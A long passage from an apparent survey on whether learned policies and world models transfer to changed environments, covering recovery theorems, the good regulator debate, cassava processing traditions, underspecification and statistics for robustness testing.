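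If umbrellas and slippery paving always appear together in training recordings, rain might cause both, or umbrellas might make the ground slippery. The recordings alone are not enough to tell which. Without further assumptions or data, no training method can turn them into a policy with low regret under every intervention, because an observer could use such a policy to work out which explanation is true.

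### Agents that pursue many goals

A robot's actions change its surroundings, so the theorem about single decisions doesn't cover most of what robots do. Richens and Everitt expected their result to extend to such cases, and judging by its title, the later paper *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even under Mediation* makes that extension. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead kept the environment fixed and varied the goal.

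Their agent receives an instruction to complete a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the depot, then load a parcel, then return", or any one of several such sequences. An instruction's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ up to depth n if, for every instruction of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The environment has finitely many states, all of which the agent can reach and observe, and its rules do not change.

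An observer can recover a transition probability from such an agent by offering it a bet. Suppose the delivery robot succeeds in 70% of its attempts to climb a certain kerb. The observer tells it either to press a left-hand button and then make 50 attempts of which at most k succeed, or to press a right-hand button and then make 50 attempts of which more than k succeed. The robot cannot influence how many attempts succeed, so it should press the button for the more likely outcome. That is the right-hand button when k = 20 and the left-hand button when k = 45. A perfect agent switches when k reaches 35, so the observer can estimate the probability of success as 35/50, or 0.7.

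For a transition whose true probability is P, the error in the recovered value is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The bet on the kerb has a depth of 101, because each attempt counts as two subgoals (make the attempt, then end up in the right place) and the button counts as one. With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error in the probability recovered from the policy is at most 0.068 at this depth and 0.022 at a depth of 1,001. Even if the agent's failure rate is one half, the error at depth 101 is at most 0.092. Apart from the factor 1 − δ, the bound at depth 101 is the formula for the typical error of a percentage estimated from 50 trials, so the policy is about as informative as watching the robot try the kerb 50 times.

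The bound is less useful for rare events. If the robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of slipping into a canal at some corner, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.005, nearly five times that probability. A competent agent could therefore treat the corner as perfectly safe without contradicting the theorem.

Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be optimal for every goal it must reach with its next action, and its policy still wouldn't narrow down any individual transition probability. A one-step choice shows at most which action is more likely to work. The agent would make the same choice whether two actions succeeded 90% and 80% of the time or 20% and 10%.

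They tested their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth, the agent failed completely on some instructions, which violated the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agent learned to follow longer instructions.

An agent needs less knowledge to handle new goals than to handle new environments. If umbrellas and wet paving always appear at the same moment in a town, an agent can plan any route there without knowing which causes the other. If someone intervenes to change when the umbrellas appear, the agent needs to know the direction of causation.

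### Uncertain agents and hidden states

The 2025 theorem assumed an agent that never acts at random and observes everything. Several papers from 2026 relax these assumptions, at some cost.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) covers agents that act at random. The failure rate has to be below one half, because an agent that flips a coin to choose a button will make the better bet half the time without knowing anything about kerbs. Below that rate, the agent's choices must carry information, though less than those of an agent that never acts at random. For 50 attempts at the kerb and a failure rate of 0.1, Cifuentes's bound on the error is about 0.11, compared with 0.068 for an agent that never acts at random. Cifuentes also shows that the agent only has to handle instructions that offer two alternatives, a far smaller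 set than all instructions of a given depth.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the limit on every goal with a limit on the average, which is closer to what anyone can measure. An agent can then fail badly at some bets if it does well on most. The recovered probabilities are also accurate only on average, so a few could be far off.

Hidden states make it harder to recover a model from a policy. If the robot's camera cannot distinguish a dry kerb from an icy one, its bets reflect a mixture of both, and different hidden worlds can lead to exactly the same behaviour. No observer can then recover the true transition probabilities from the policy. Nayebi instead proves that an agent with low average regret on bets about what happens next must remember two trips differently if the difference between them, such as a slide at the last corner, clearly changes what will probably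 happen next. Cifuentes also extends the recovery theorem to partly hidden environments, but according to Nayebi the goals in that version still refer to things the agent can observe.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question whether the competence these theorems assume is realistic. They prove that if an agent is less than optimal and chooses its actions from the current state and the instruction alone, then for any failure rate below 1, some instruction is long enough to make the agent exceed it. They therefore test one transition at a time, using only bets that depend on that transition. If the agent passes, its implied probability for that transition is close to the true one, even if it is wrong about other transitions. For the kerb, with 50 attempts and a failure rate of 0.1, their bound on the difference is about 0.04. However, the procedure takes the true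 probability as an input, so it can check an agent's knowledge of a kerb that engineers have already measured but can't replace the measurement.

### What a policy can do without a model

All of these results assume an agent that copes with a very wide range of tests, and the conclusion weakens quickly as that range narrows. If the agent in the guessing game only meets values of q up to 0.2, the chance that Y is 1 never falls below 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so an agent that always guesses 1 has no regret. An observer who sees its perfect record learns only that the original probability is at least 0.5/0.8 = 0.625.

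A policy without a model generally keeps working after any shift that leaves the best action unchanged. Suppose the delivery robot stops whenever something is within two metres. This rule works in any street, in any light and with any number of pedestrians, as long as the robot can detect obstacles and needs less than two metres to stop. It fails on ice, where the robot needs four metres to stop. Engineers could change the distance in the rule to four metres, but the robot would then keep stopping unnecessarily on crowded dry pavements. To work well on both surfaces, the rule has to depend on how slippery the ground is, which means it contains some information about how slipperiness affects braking.

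The theorems also do not establish how the policy uses the information. If the best guess for every value of q were listed in a table, an observer could recover the 0.7 from the row where the guess changes, even though the table contains no calculation of probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy encodes a world model but explicitly make no claim that the agent plans with it. The term "world model" adds to the confusion because it can cover much more than a predictor of the next state. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, applies it to any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics.

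Researchers have to look inside a network to find out whether it uses such information. Li and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, and found a representation of the board in its activations. When they altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to match the altered board, even for positions that could not occur in a real game. This is evidence that the network uses the representation, which the recovery theorems cannot provide. But the representation is of the current state, and a model of dynamics would also have to predict what follows from each action.

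Engineers increasingly control systems they don't understand, and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins accurately without explaining how they fold. Under the heading "No competence without understanding", Richens and Everitt make the more ambitious argument that this gap in understanding can be closed, because a controller that performs well under enough changes must encode a causal model, which people could then recover and read.

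That is true in principle, but it is of little use to the engineers of a present-day robot. They would need a list of the relevant variables, the reward function, and a way to tell the policy about interventions on each variable, including hidden ones. Researchers have managed this with two hidden variables and with 20 states, but nobody has such a list for a camera image of a street. The argument also holds only if the policy is robust. If engineers don't yet know whether the policy will perform well in a new town, they can't assume that its choices reflect how the town works.

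Extracting a model from a policy could still help find errors. Richens and colleagues note that if an agent acts consistently on a mistaken model, their method returns the mistaken model. For example, an extracted model in which umbrellas make paving slippery would show that the policy acts on that false assumption.

### The case against internal models

Rodney Brooks's *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) makes the best-known case for doing without models. Robots of the time typically built a description of the room, planned a path through it and then moved, so they coped badly when somebody moved a chair. Brooks instead built his robots from layers of simple reactions. The lowest layer steered away from nearby objects, another made the robot wander, and a third sent it towards distant places it could detect. No layer kept a map, in keeping with Brooks's slogan that the world is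 its own best model. The robots worked in ordinary offices with people walking about because they relied on current sensor readings, whereas a stored map may be out of date.

His robots are good examples of transfer because the right response to a wall half a metre ahead is the same in a new office, even if the layout is completely different. For a similar reason, Mesbah and Wu's world models held up better in new rooms when they received distances to obstacles instead of coordinates.

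Brooks also expected this approach to scale up to human-level intelligence. The 2025 theorem is relevant to that claim because it shows that an agent that reliably follows long and varied instructions must encode the dynamics of its environment, even if its designers gave it no model. Richens and colleagues take this to mean that there is no model-free path to general agents. The theorem does not apply to an obstacle-avoiding robot, which does not have to choose between two 50-step plans. It also does not require designers to build an explicit model, since a network trained only to choose actions could learn the dynamics anyway.

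An older result seems to go much further. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), Conant and Ashby studied regulators, which respond to disturbances to keep some outcome steady. People still cite their theorem as proof that effective control needs an internal model. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), for example, accepts this reading and says that a thermostat contains a model of room temperature in the relevant sense.

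Conant and Ashby's proof supports a much weaker claim than their paper's title. It shows that a regulator that works without unnecessary complexity gives one fixed response to each state of the system. They call this mapping from states to responses a model, but it may give the same response to every state. By this definition, a paperweight would count as a model of the wind, because it keeps papers in place whichever way the wind blows. Richens and colleagues therefore don't accept a constant response as evidence of a model, and Nayebi adds that constant responses stop being good enough once a task requires coordination over several steps.

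In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues offer a replacement that applies to every regulator. They call an agent a good regulator if, from some starting conditions, it and its environment stay within acceptable limits indefinitely. An observer can then interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about which situations are possible, and these beliefs change consistently with new sensor readings. The beliefs are part of the observer's interpretation, so an observer who chose different limits could attribute different ones. They may also be trivial. The paperweight has one internal state, so its "belief" about the wind never changes. Virgo and colleagues use this to explain the many simulated creatures that perform tasks with no apparent model.

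Their theorem covers more systems than the one by Richens and colleagues, but it implies less about each of them. If even a paperweight counts as having a model, knowing that a robot has one doesn't help its engineers predict whether it will work in another town.

### Practices that people cannot explain

People also use policies they can't explain, and examples from the history of technology go back much further than those from machine learning. Anthropologists disagree about how much people had to understand to develop these policies.

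Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) tested this question with 14 chains of five volunteers in *Causal Understanding Is Not Necessary for the Improvement of Culturally Evolving Technology*. Each volunteer had five attempts to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that the volunteer could slide towards the hub or the rim. Weights near the hub make a wheel easier to set spinning, and an uneven arrangement can give it a push at the start. The next volunteer in the chain received the last two arrangements and their speeds.

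The wheels became faster along the chains. But when Derex and colleagues showed the volunteers pairs of wheels and asked which would be faster, later volunteers did no better than earlier ones. In a second set of chains, volunteers could also pass on a written theory, but their wheels improved no more than those in the first set. Most theories dealt with only one of the two effects, and people who received one tended to learn about that effect and neglect the other.

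In *Technical Reasoning Is Important for Cumulative Technological Culture*, Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021) disputed that conclusion. They repeated part of the experiment and found that understanding increased along with wheel speed. This weakens the claim that the volunteers learned nothing about how the wheel worked, but it doesn't show that their understanding produced the faster wheels, because people may also learn from the better wheels they inherit. Evidence from outside the laboratory is also mixed. For *The Role of Causal Knowledge in the Evolution of Traditional Technology*, Harris, Boyd and Wood (2021) questioned Hadza bow makers in Tanzania and found that they understood some of the mechanics that matter in a bow but not others.

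The more important limitation for transfer is that every wheel ran on the same track. The chains searched for a good arrangement in one environment, where trial and error can succeed without a theory. On a much longer track, a push at the start would probably matter less, and the best arrangement might be different. Someone who inherited only the arrangement would have no reason to expect this and would have to start experimenting again.

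Cassava, a root crop from South America, is a case where the environment did change. Bitter varieties contain compounds that release cyanide. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon make the roots safe. They scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the fibre, starch and liquid, then boil the liquid and leave the solids for two more days before baking them. Grating breaks open the plant's cells, which lets an enzyme release the cyanide so that it can escape.

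Henrich argues that an individual judging by results would be unlikely to discover this procedure or even to keep it up. Boiling alone removes most of the bitterness and prevents immediate illness. The damage from small doses of cyanide takes years to appear, and by then it is hard to connect with food. A woman who dropped the slow steps would save hours of work every day and notice nothing wrong. The procedure survives because people copy it faithfully, including the steps whose purpose they can't see.

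Some farmers understand part of why processing cassava works. In *The Importance of Being Bitter* (1998), Chiwona-Karltun and colleagues interviewed cassava growers in Malawi, who knew that the bitter roots were poisonous unless processed. Some preferred them for that reason, since thieves were less likely to take roots that they couldn't eat straight away. Knowing that bitter roots are dangerous gives farmers a reason to process them, but they can't work out from that alone whether one day of soaking would work as well as three.

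According to Henrich, the Portuguese took cassava to West Africa in the seventeenth century without the Amazonian methods of preparing it, and chronic cyanide poisoning is still a problem in parts of Africa. This shows what can happen when people adopt a crop without the practice that made it safe, rather than a failure of the practice itself. Many African communities later developed effective methods of their own, often based on soaking the roots for several days.

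People later used some of those methods under new conditions. Banea, Poulter and Rosling (1992), in *Shortcuts in Cassava Processing and Risk of Dietary Cyanide Exposure in Zaire*, studied an area affected by konzo, a permanent paralysis of the legs. Families there had begun to sell large amounts of cassava to the capital and had shortened the soaking to keep up with demand. The roots and the chemistry had not changed, but families now had a reason to save time, and nobody could tell from the taste or from the next day's health that the last days of soaking mattered.

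Mozambique's Ministry of Health (1984) reported in *Mantakassa* that more than 1,000 people in the north of the country developed the same kind of paralysis during a drought in 1981. Drought raises the amount of cyanide that cassava can release, and hungry families were also processing the roots less thoroughly. Because the two causes acted together, we can't tell from this epidemic whether the usual procedure would have been enough for the more poisonous roots. But either change means that someone has to decide how much processing is enough, and they can't work that out from the procedure alone.

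People who know the chemistry can make that decision and also invent steps that no tradition includes. The chemist Howard Bradbury worked out that cassava flour still contains some of the enzyme that releases cyanide. If people wet the flour, spread it in a thin layer and leave it for a few hours, much of the remaining cyanide escapes as gas. Banea and colleagues (2012) introduced this method in a Congolese village where konzo was common, and reported no new cases during the trial.

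## Does a record of success show that a policy will transfer?

A record of success does not by itself show that a policy will transfer. Two policies, or two internal models that could underlie one policy, may agree in every recorded situation but differ when conditions change. Similarly, until families in Zaire shortened the time they soaked cassava, they could not tell from their safe meals whether the last few days of soaking mattered.

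### Equal scores, different failures

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem in predictive models. It calls a training procedure underspecified if the procedure could produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These models score the same, so an arbitrary detail such as the random seed determines which one the engineers get.

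The simplest example is an epidemic forecast with two unknowns: β, the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D, the average number of days for which a person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D per day, so early case counts determine only this difference. The rate is 0.1 both when β = 0.2 and D = 10 (0.2 − 0.1) and when β = 0.6 and D = 2 (0.6 − 0.5), so the two early curves are nearly identical. But in the standard model, about 15% of the population are infectious at the peak in the first case and about 1.5% in the second.

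D'Amour and colleagues found the same effect in neural networks. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier on the same photographs, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not detectably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. Large-scale pretraining did not remove the problem. Thirty copies of a bigger model, all fine-tuned from one pretrained network, also had a standard deviation of 0.1 points on ordinary photographs, but 1.9 points when the contrast changed.

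This failure differs from the brake-light problem, where the recordings themselves favour a bad cue. If every accurate model had to rely on the same cue, identically trained copies would fail in much the same way. The copies instead fail differently, which shows that the training data also allowed better models and that the engineers got theirs by chance.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 270 small transformers that judged strings of parentheses. Every training string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a model could succeed by checking the nesting or simply by counting. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. But when they were tested on strings such as ")(", where the numbers match but the nesting is wrong, one group of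 models rejected nearly all of the strings and another accepted nearly all of them.

A small third group judged the unfamiliar strings by their first symbol. These models could not have used that rule on familiar strings, because it misjudges half of the incorrect ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar data. If so, a policy can behave well in training and still contain a bad rule.

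### Predicting an agent from its behaviour

An observer might hope to predict a competent agent better, because its choices should follow from what it has learned about the world. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how far this hope is justified. They assume the agent always takes the best action according to its internal model. The observer knows the agent's goal and has records of its circumstances, actions and results in training, but cannot inspect the model.

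They also assume that the agent is grounded in its training environment, so its model gives the right probabilities for the results of every available action there. In a new environment, the observer can rule out an action if it would not be best under any internal model that fits the records. The agent is weakly predictable there if the observer can rule out at least one action, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

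In the main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, X and Y. Patients fall into five equally common types, but neither the AI nor the observer can tell which type a patient is.

| Patient type | Blood pressure | Recovers with X | Recovers with Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | No | Yes |
| 2 | Low | No | Yes |
| 3 | Low | Yes | No |
| 4 | High | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Low | No | No |

X cures 40% of patients and Y cures 60%, so a grounded AI that aims to cure as many as possible chooses Y. If the hospital also gives everyone a second drug that keeps blood pressure high, nothing changes for types 1 and 4, because their blood pressure was already high. But types 2, 3 and 5 never had high blood pressure in training, so the records don't show how they would then respond to either treatment.

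With the drug, Y therefore cures at least 40% of patients (types 1 and 4) and at most 100%, while X cures at least 20% (type 4) and at most 80%. Y's advantage over X is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 in the worst case for Y, and X's advantage over Y is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 in the worst case for X. The observer can't rule out either treatment, because that would require the other one's advantage to be positive even in its worst case.

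Bellot and colleagues also construct two complete models that fit all the training records. Among patients on the drug, Y cures 80% and X cures 20% in the first model, while Y cures 40% and X cures 80% in the second. An AI with the first model would keep prescribing Y and an AI with the second would switch to X, although nobody could have told the two AIs apart until then.

In the records, Y cured every patient with high blood pressure, while X cured only half of them. These results may not carry over to patients given the drug, because the recorded patients had high blood pressure without it. A hidden factor, such as general fitness, may have influenced both their blood pressure and their recovery. If so, raising other patients' blood pressure with the drug would not make them respond to treatment in the same way.

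This doesn't contradict the theorems that robust agents encode world models, because those theorems assume the observer can find out what the agent would do under many interventions or goals. The uncertainty is greater if the observer doesn't know the goal. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that the same behaviour can fit many combinations of a model and a goal. A delivery robot might avoid a street because it predicts ice there or because it loses reward for making noise outside a hospital. An agent's mistakes add to the uncertainty. For agents that are not competent at every goal, Lu and colleagues show how to construct a false model of the environment in which the same policy would look competent.

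### Actions that nobody tried

Bellot and colleagues assume that the records include both treatments for every kind of patient. Deployed agents rarely produce such records, because they keep taking the action they rate best. In *Dual-Frontier*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved that the cause of such an agent's poor performance can remain undetermined no matter how many episodes are recorded.

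They divide the agent into a world model and a decision rule, which uses the model's predictions to choose actions. Let J be the agent's return, J* the best possible return, and J° the return that the same decision rule would achieve with a perfect world model. The agent's shortfall is then

J* − J = (J* − J°) + (J° − J),

where the first bracket is the decision rule's share and the second is the world model's.

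Their proof can be restated using the delivery robot. Suppose a delivery earns a reward of 1 and there are three bridges. Bridge 1 is always closed, bridge 3 is always open, and bridge 2 is open with an unknown probability. The world model predicts that all three are closed. The decision rule compares only bridges 1 and 2 and chooses bridge 1 if they tie. The robot therefore goes to bridge 1 every day and earns nothing.

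If bridge 2 is always open, the robot would have gone there with a perfect world model, so the whole shortfall comes from the world model. If bridge 2 is always closed, a perfect world model would have made no difference, so the whole shortfall comes from the decision rule, which never evaluates bridge 3. If bridge 2 is open 70% of the time, the world model accounts for 70% of the shortfall and the decision rule for 30%.

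The robot's log is identical in all these cases, and another thousand days at bridge 1 wouldn't help to tell them apart. The world model also looks perfect in the log, because it correctly predicted the result of every trip the robot made. Even an engineer who knows the decision rule and the world model in full can't work out the shares. Any method of estimating them from the log will have an average error of at least 0.5 for some probability of bridge 2 being open, so no method can guarantee a smaller average error than always guessing 0.5.

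A record of success can have the same gap. If bridge 1 had been open every day, the log would contain only successful deliveries, and nobody could tell from it how the robot would cope once bridge 1 closed.

Engineers can fill the gap by sending the robot to bridge 2 often enough to estimate how often it is open. Zhu and colleagues tested this remedy on 400 pairs of small simulated worlds. The worlds in each pair produced the same record and differed only in the result of one untried action. The researchers correctly identified the source of the shortfall in 50.25% of cases from the record alone, no better than chance, and in every case after targeted trials. They built these worlds to be ambiguous, so the experiment doesn't show how often real agents' records are ambiguous in this way.

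### What narrows the uncertainty

Records are more informative if many of the training situations already resembled the new one. In the medical example, let p be the share of training patients with high blood pressure, and let x and y be the cure rates of X and Y among them. With the drug, Y cures at least py of all patients. X cures at most px + (1 − p), which assumes that it cures everyone whose blood pressure the drug has raised. The observer can rule out X if

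py > px + (1 − p), which means p > 1/(1 + y − x).

Here y − x is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so p would have to be above two-thirds, but it is only 0.4. Even if Y had cured everyone with high blood pressure and X had cured none of them, high blood pressure would still have had to affect more than half of the training patients.

Records from several environments can help meet this condition. Suppose that a new hospital will fix both blood pressure and diet, and only 40% of the original patients happened to have both at the new values. If the AI has also worked in a hospital that fixed everyone's diet, and 80% of the patients there had high blood pressure, p rises from 0.4 to 0.8. A difference in cure rates of just over 25 percentage points is then enough to rule out the worse treatment. Bellot and colleagues prove the general result, which requires the AI to be grounded in each of these environments.

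How much the observer and the AI know about the change also matters. The table gives each treatment's worst-case advantage, where −1 means that the records provide no information.

| What they know about the change | Y over X | X over Y |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure will be different, but not how | −1 | −1 |
| 90% of patients will have high blood pressure, up from 40% | −0.55 | −1 |
| The drug will give everyone high blood pressure | −0.4 | −0.8 |

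The first row is exact. If nobody knows how a mechanism will change, no record of behaviour can rule out any action. The second row, which applies to patients with high blood pressure, may be too pessimistic, because Bellot and colleagues don't prove that their bound is the best possible in this case. The third row assumes that the AI is perfectly grounded. If the AI's model may be wrong by up to 0.1 in total variation, the figures fall to −0.55 and −0.88.

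Knowledge of causes can narrow the range further. If the observer and the AI both knew that no hidden factor influenced both blood pressure and recovery, they could expect patients on the drug to respond like patients who already had high blood pressure. Y would then be the better treatment, and the observer could rule out X.

Engineers can sometimes detect underspecification by comparing copies of a model, even without knowing any right answers in the new environment. When D'Amour and colleagues compared their 50 classifiers in pairs, the pairs disagreed on about 25% of ordinary photographs and 51% of photographs that showed the same kinds of object in unusual settings. Such disagreement is a sign that training did not settle how the model behaves in the new environment. Agreement is less informative, because all the copies may rely on the same false cue.

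Another approach is to look inside the model. Li and colleagues examined their transformers' attention heads, the components that control how much the network draws on each symbol. In some models, a head consistently distinguished points in a familiar string where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones from other points. Models with such a head usually also applied the nesting rule to the unfamiliar strings.

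Nesting-related attention heads did not always help models apply the rule to unfamiliar strings. When Li and colleagues forced the heads to spread their attention evenly, models with one type of head became worse at this, but models with another type became better. The same change lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, so an engineer who tested the heads only on familiar strings would have concluded that the heads hardly mattered.

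Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) had more success with causal tests in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They identified internal features that contribute to a language model's correct answers on familiar inputs, then used them to predict whether its answers would be correct on unfamiliar ones. According to Li and colleagues, these features predicted errors better than features with no causal role. Together, the two results suggest that a feature's causal role is useful evidence but not essential for prediction. Li and colleagues' method is harder to apply to a driving policy because they had hundreds of models to compare and knew in advance which rules the models might have learned.

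### Are real changes milder than the worst case?

A practical engineer may object that these bounds allow for absurd cases. For X to beat Y by 40 points, X would have to work for every patient whose blood pressure the drug raised, and Y for none of them. Real changes may rarely be this extreme.

The best evidence for this reply comes from experiments on people. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, used 680 studies at 65 sites from two projects in which many laboratories had repeated the same social-science experiments. They took the full results from one site but only the participants' characteristics, such as age, gender and education, from another. They then calculated a range that should contain the second site's result.

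Ranges adjusted only for the participants' characteristics missed the result too often, so the sites also differed in ways those characteristics did not capture. But when Jin and colleagues put both kinds of difference on a standard scale, the uncaptured difference was often smaller than the difference in characteristics. Ranges based on this relationship contained the result about as often as they should. Worst-case ranges did too, but they were much wider than necessary.

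Jin and colleagues suggest that this pattern arises when many small, random influences separate two places. D'Amour and colleagues show theoretically why randomness matters. They chose a small shift in the inputs to harm one simple network, and it roughly tripled that network's error. The same shift was arbitrary for another network with equal accuracy in training, and it had very little effect on that network's error.

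However, the laboratories were trying to copy one another. Jin and colleagues warn that the pattern may not hold if, for example, one study recruits students and the next only middle-aged people. A drug that changes everyone's blood pressure is also a large, deliberate change rather than many small, accidental ones.

A change that looks mild to people can also severely harm a policy's performance. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) tested agents that plan with learned world models and found that mild visual changes sharply reduced most models' planning success. The size of the prediction errors was of little use in identifying which plans would fail. In a task called Push-T, the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped, even in the least familiar settings.

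To support the reply for learned policies, researchers would need evidence like that of Jin and colleagues. They would have to follow many policies into new places, measuring the visible change beforehand and the drop in return afterwards. If the size of the visible change reliably set an upper limit on the drop, including in places not used to work out the relationship, engineers could use it to estimate the risk of the next move. The sample would also have to include the kind of change they expect, because a hundred successful moves between similar suburbs would be little evidence of how a delivery robot will handle its first snowfall.

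## How is robustness to a changed environment tested?

A log covers only the situations a policy has encountered, so researchers usually have to create others to test how the policy will handle them. They can generate new contexts, vary chosen factors, search for situations that cause failures, or rebuild a real place in a simulator. They can also reweight old records, or prove a result for a whole set of situations. The later methods in this list can support stronger claims but need stronger assumptions.

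### Fresh contexts from the same generator

The simplest test trains a policy in some contexts and evaluates it in others, as Cobbe and colleagues did with CoinRun levels. *Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to policies that control heating and ventilation. It has a training set and a test set drawn from 1,000 generated buildings of each of six types, from small houses to offices with 15 separately controlled zones. The reward penalises uncomfortable temperatures and, in some tasks, energy use. Because some buildings are harder to heat than others, the benchmark also includes a score that divides the policy's return by that of a conventional controller in the same building. This score is a practical substitute for regret, which can't be calculated when the best possible return is unknown.

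A test like this measures average return in unfamiliar contexts and detects policies that have memorised their training set. It can't reveal a weakness in conditions the generator never produces, and a low score doesn't show which property of a building caused it.

Kirk and colleagues argue against relying on random level generation alone because of this second problem. In a purely generated game, a context is just a random seed, and level 4,017 has no meaningful relation to level 4,018. Researchers can vary only the number of training levels. To test whether a policy copes with longer corridors, they would first have to work out which levels have them. They also can't easily confirm that a test level combines features in a way that no training level did. If the policy trains on seeds from across the full range, testing it on a few held-back ones checks for little except memorisation.

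Kirk and colleagues prefer environments in which a generator fills in the details and researchers control the factors they want to study. *Building2Building* follows this pattern in four settings. One keeps the building the same and changes the reward. Another changes the climate and the building's materials. A third changes which equipment the policy can control, and the last moves the policy to a different type of building.

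### How many trials are enough?

Any such test measures a sample of trials, so its result is uncertain. Suppose a robot succeeds in 63 of 70 trials, or 90%. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* gives a 95% confidence interval of 80.5% to 95.9% for its true success rate. The limits come from the Clopper-Pearson method. If the true rate were 80.5%, the robot would succeed 63 times or more in only 2.5% of such tests, and if it were 95.9%, the robot would succeed 63 times or fewer in only 2.5% of them. With 1,030 trials, about fifteen times as many, and the same 90% success rate, the interval is roughly four times narrower, from 88.0% to 91.8%.

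A perfect test record also doesn't show that the robot never fails. If it fails with probability p on each trial, its chance of completing 300 trials without a failure is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This is 5% when p is about 0.01, so a robot with no failures in 300 trials could still have a failure rate of about 1%. In general, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. To show with the same confidence that the robot fails less than once in 10,000 deliveries, its engineers would need about 30,000 deliveries without a failure.

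These calculations assume that the trials are independent and take place in the conditions where the robot will work. Suppose the 300 trials were ten runs on each of 30 streets, and success depends almost entirely on the street. The engineers would then have evidence about only 30 streets, and up to about 10% of streets could still be impassable for the robot. If the next town has different kinds of street, the interval doesn't apply there.

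Comparing two policies takes more trials than most people expect. If the first succeeds in 63 of 70 trials and the second in 56 of 70, the difference is 10 percentage points, but its 95% interval is about −2 to 22 points. Testing both policies in the same 70 situations can help. Suppose the second policy also fails in all 7 situations where the first fails. Their results then differ in only 7 situations, and the first policy succeeds in all of them. If the policies were equally good, the probability that one of them would succeed in all 7 would be only 2 × (½)⁷, or 1.6%.

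### Varying named factors

A factor grid shows where a policy stops working. Researchers vary two physical settings and measure the return at every combination of the chosen values. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* did this for four simulated tasks. One was balancing a pendulum, and the others were moving a robot with one, two or four legs forward. The settings were mass and gravity for the pendulum, and body mass and floor friction for the robots. Each setting took 15 values between 0.1 and 4.5 times its default, giving 225 combinations per task.

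The familiar range ended at 3.0 times the default. The policy trained only at the default values, but its reward function came from an outer search. The search added a weighted sum of the robot's state and actions to the ordinary reward, trained a policy with each set of weights, and measured each policy's return in 25 validation environments with multipliers between 0.1 and 3.0. It then favoured the weights that had worked best and repeated the process for up to 100 rounds. The validation environments influenced the policy only through the returns used to choose the weights.

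When either mass or friction went above 3.0 and the other stayed within the range, the policy kept earning high returns on most tasks. When both went far above 3.0, its returns dropped sharply. Testing mass and friction separately would not have revealed this drop.

An average over the whole grid could also hide the drop. If the 15 values are evenly spaced, both settings are within the familiar range in 100 combinations, exactly one is outside it in another 100, and both are outside it in 25. A policy that earned its full return in the first two groups and nothing in the third would still average 89% of the full return. Researchers should therefore report the three groups separately.

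The same experiment shows why the number of training runs matters as well as the number of test episodes. On the one-legged robot, the new method averaged a return of 1,674 on test environments within the familiar range, compared with 622 for ordinary training, but each figure came from only five runs. The paper used a rank-sum test, which considers only the order of the results. All five runs of the new method beat all five runs of ordinary training, the most extreme result possible. Ten results can divide into two groups of five in 252 ways, so if the methods were equally good, the chance of such a complete split in either direction would be 2/252, or 0.0079. Because the paper made eight comparisons, it required a p-value below 0.05/8 = 0.00625, which no result from five runs per method could reach. One more run of each method would have made significance possible. The lack of a significant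 result is therefore no evidence that the method failed. The paper acknowledges, however, that some of the gain may come from selecting the best of many trained policies rather than from the reward itself.

Full grids become impractical as factors are added. Ten factors with 15 values each have about 577 billion combinations. Testing every pair of factors takes only 45 grids with 10,125 combinations in total, but this would miss a failure that requires three changes at once. Another approach is to vary all the factors randomly in every trial and work out afterwards which of them accompany failure, as NVIDIA does in its RoboLab simulator. If θ stands for the conditions and x for the outcome, Bayes' rule gives

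P(θ | x) ∝ P(x | θ) P(θ).

For example, suppose the simulator moves the camera in half of all trials, and 80% of the failures occur in those trials. The robot is then four times as likely to fail with the camera moved. If the simulator sets the camera's position independently of everything else, moving the camera must be a cause of the extra failures. But the method can find only factors that somebody thought to vary. If every trial uses a dry table, the results can't show that the robot drops wet cups.

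### Searching for failures

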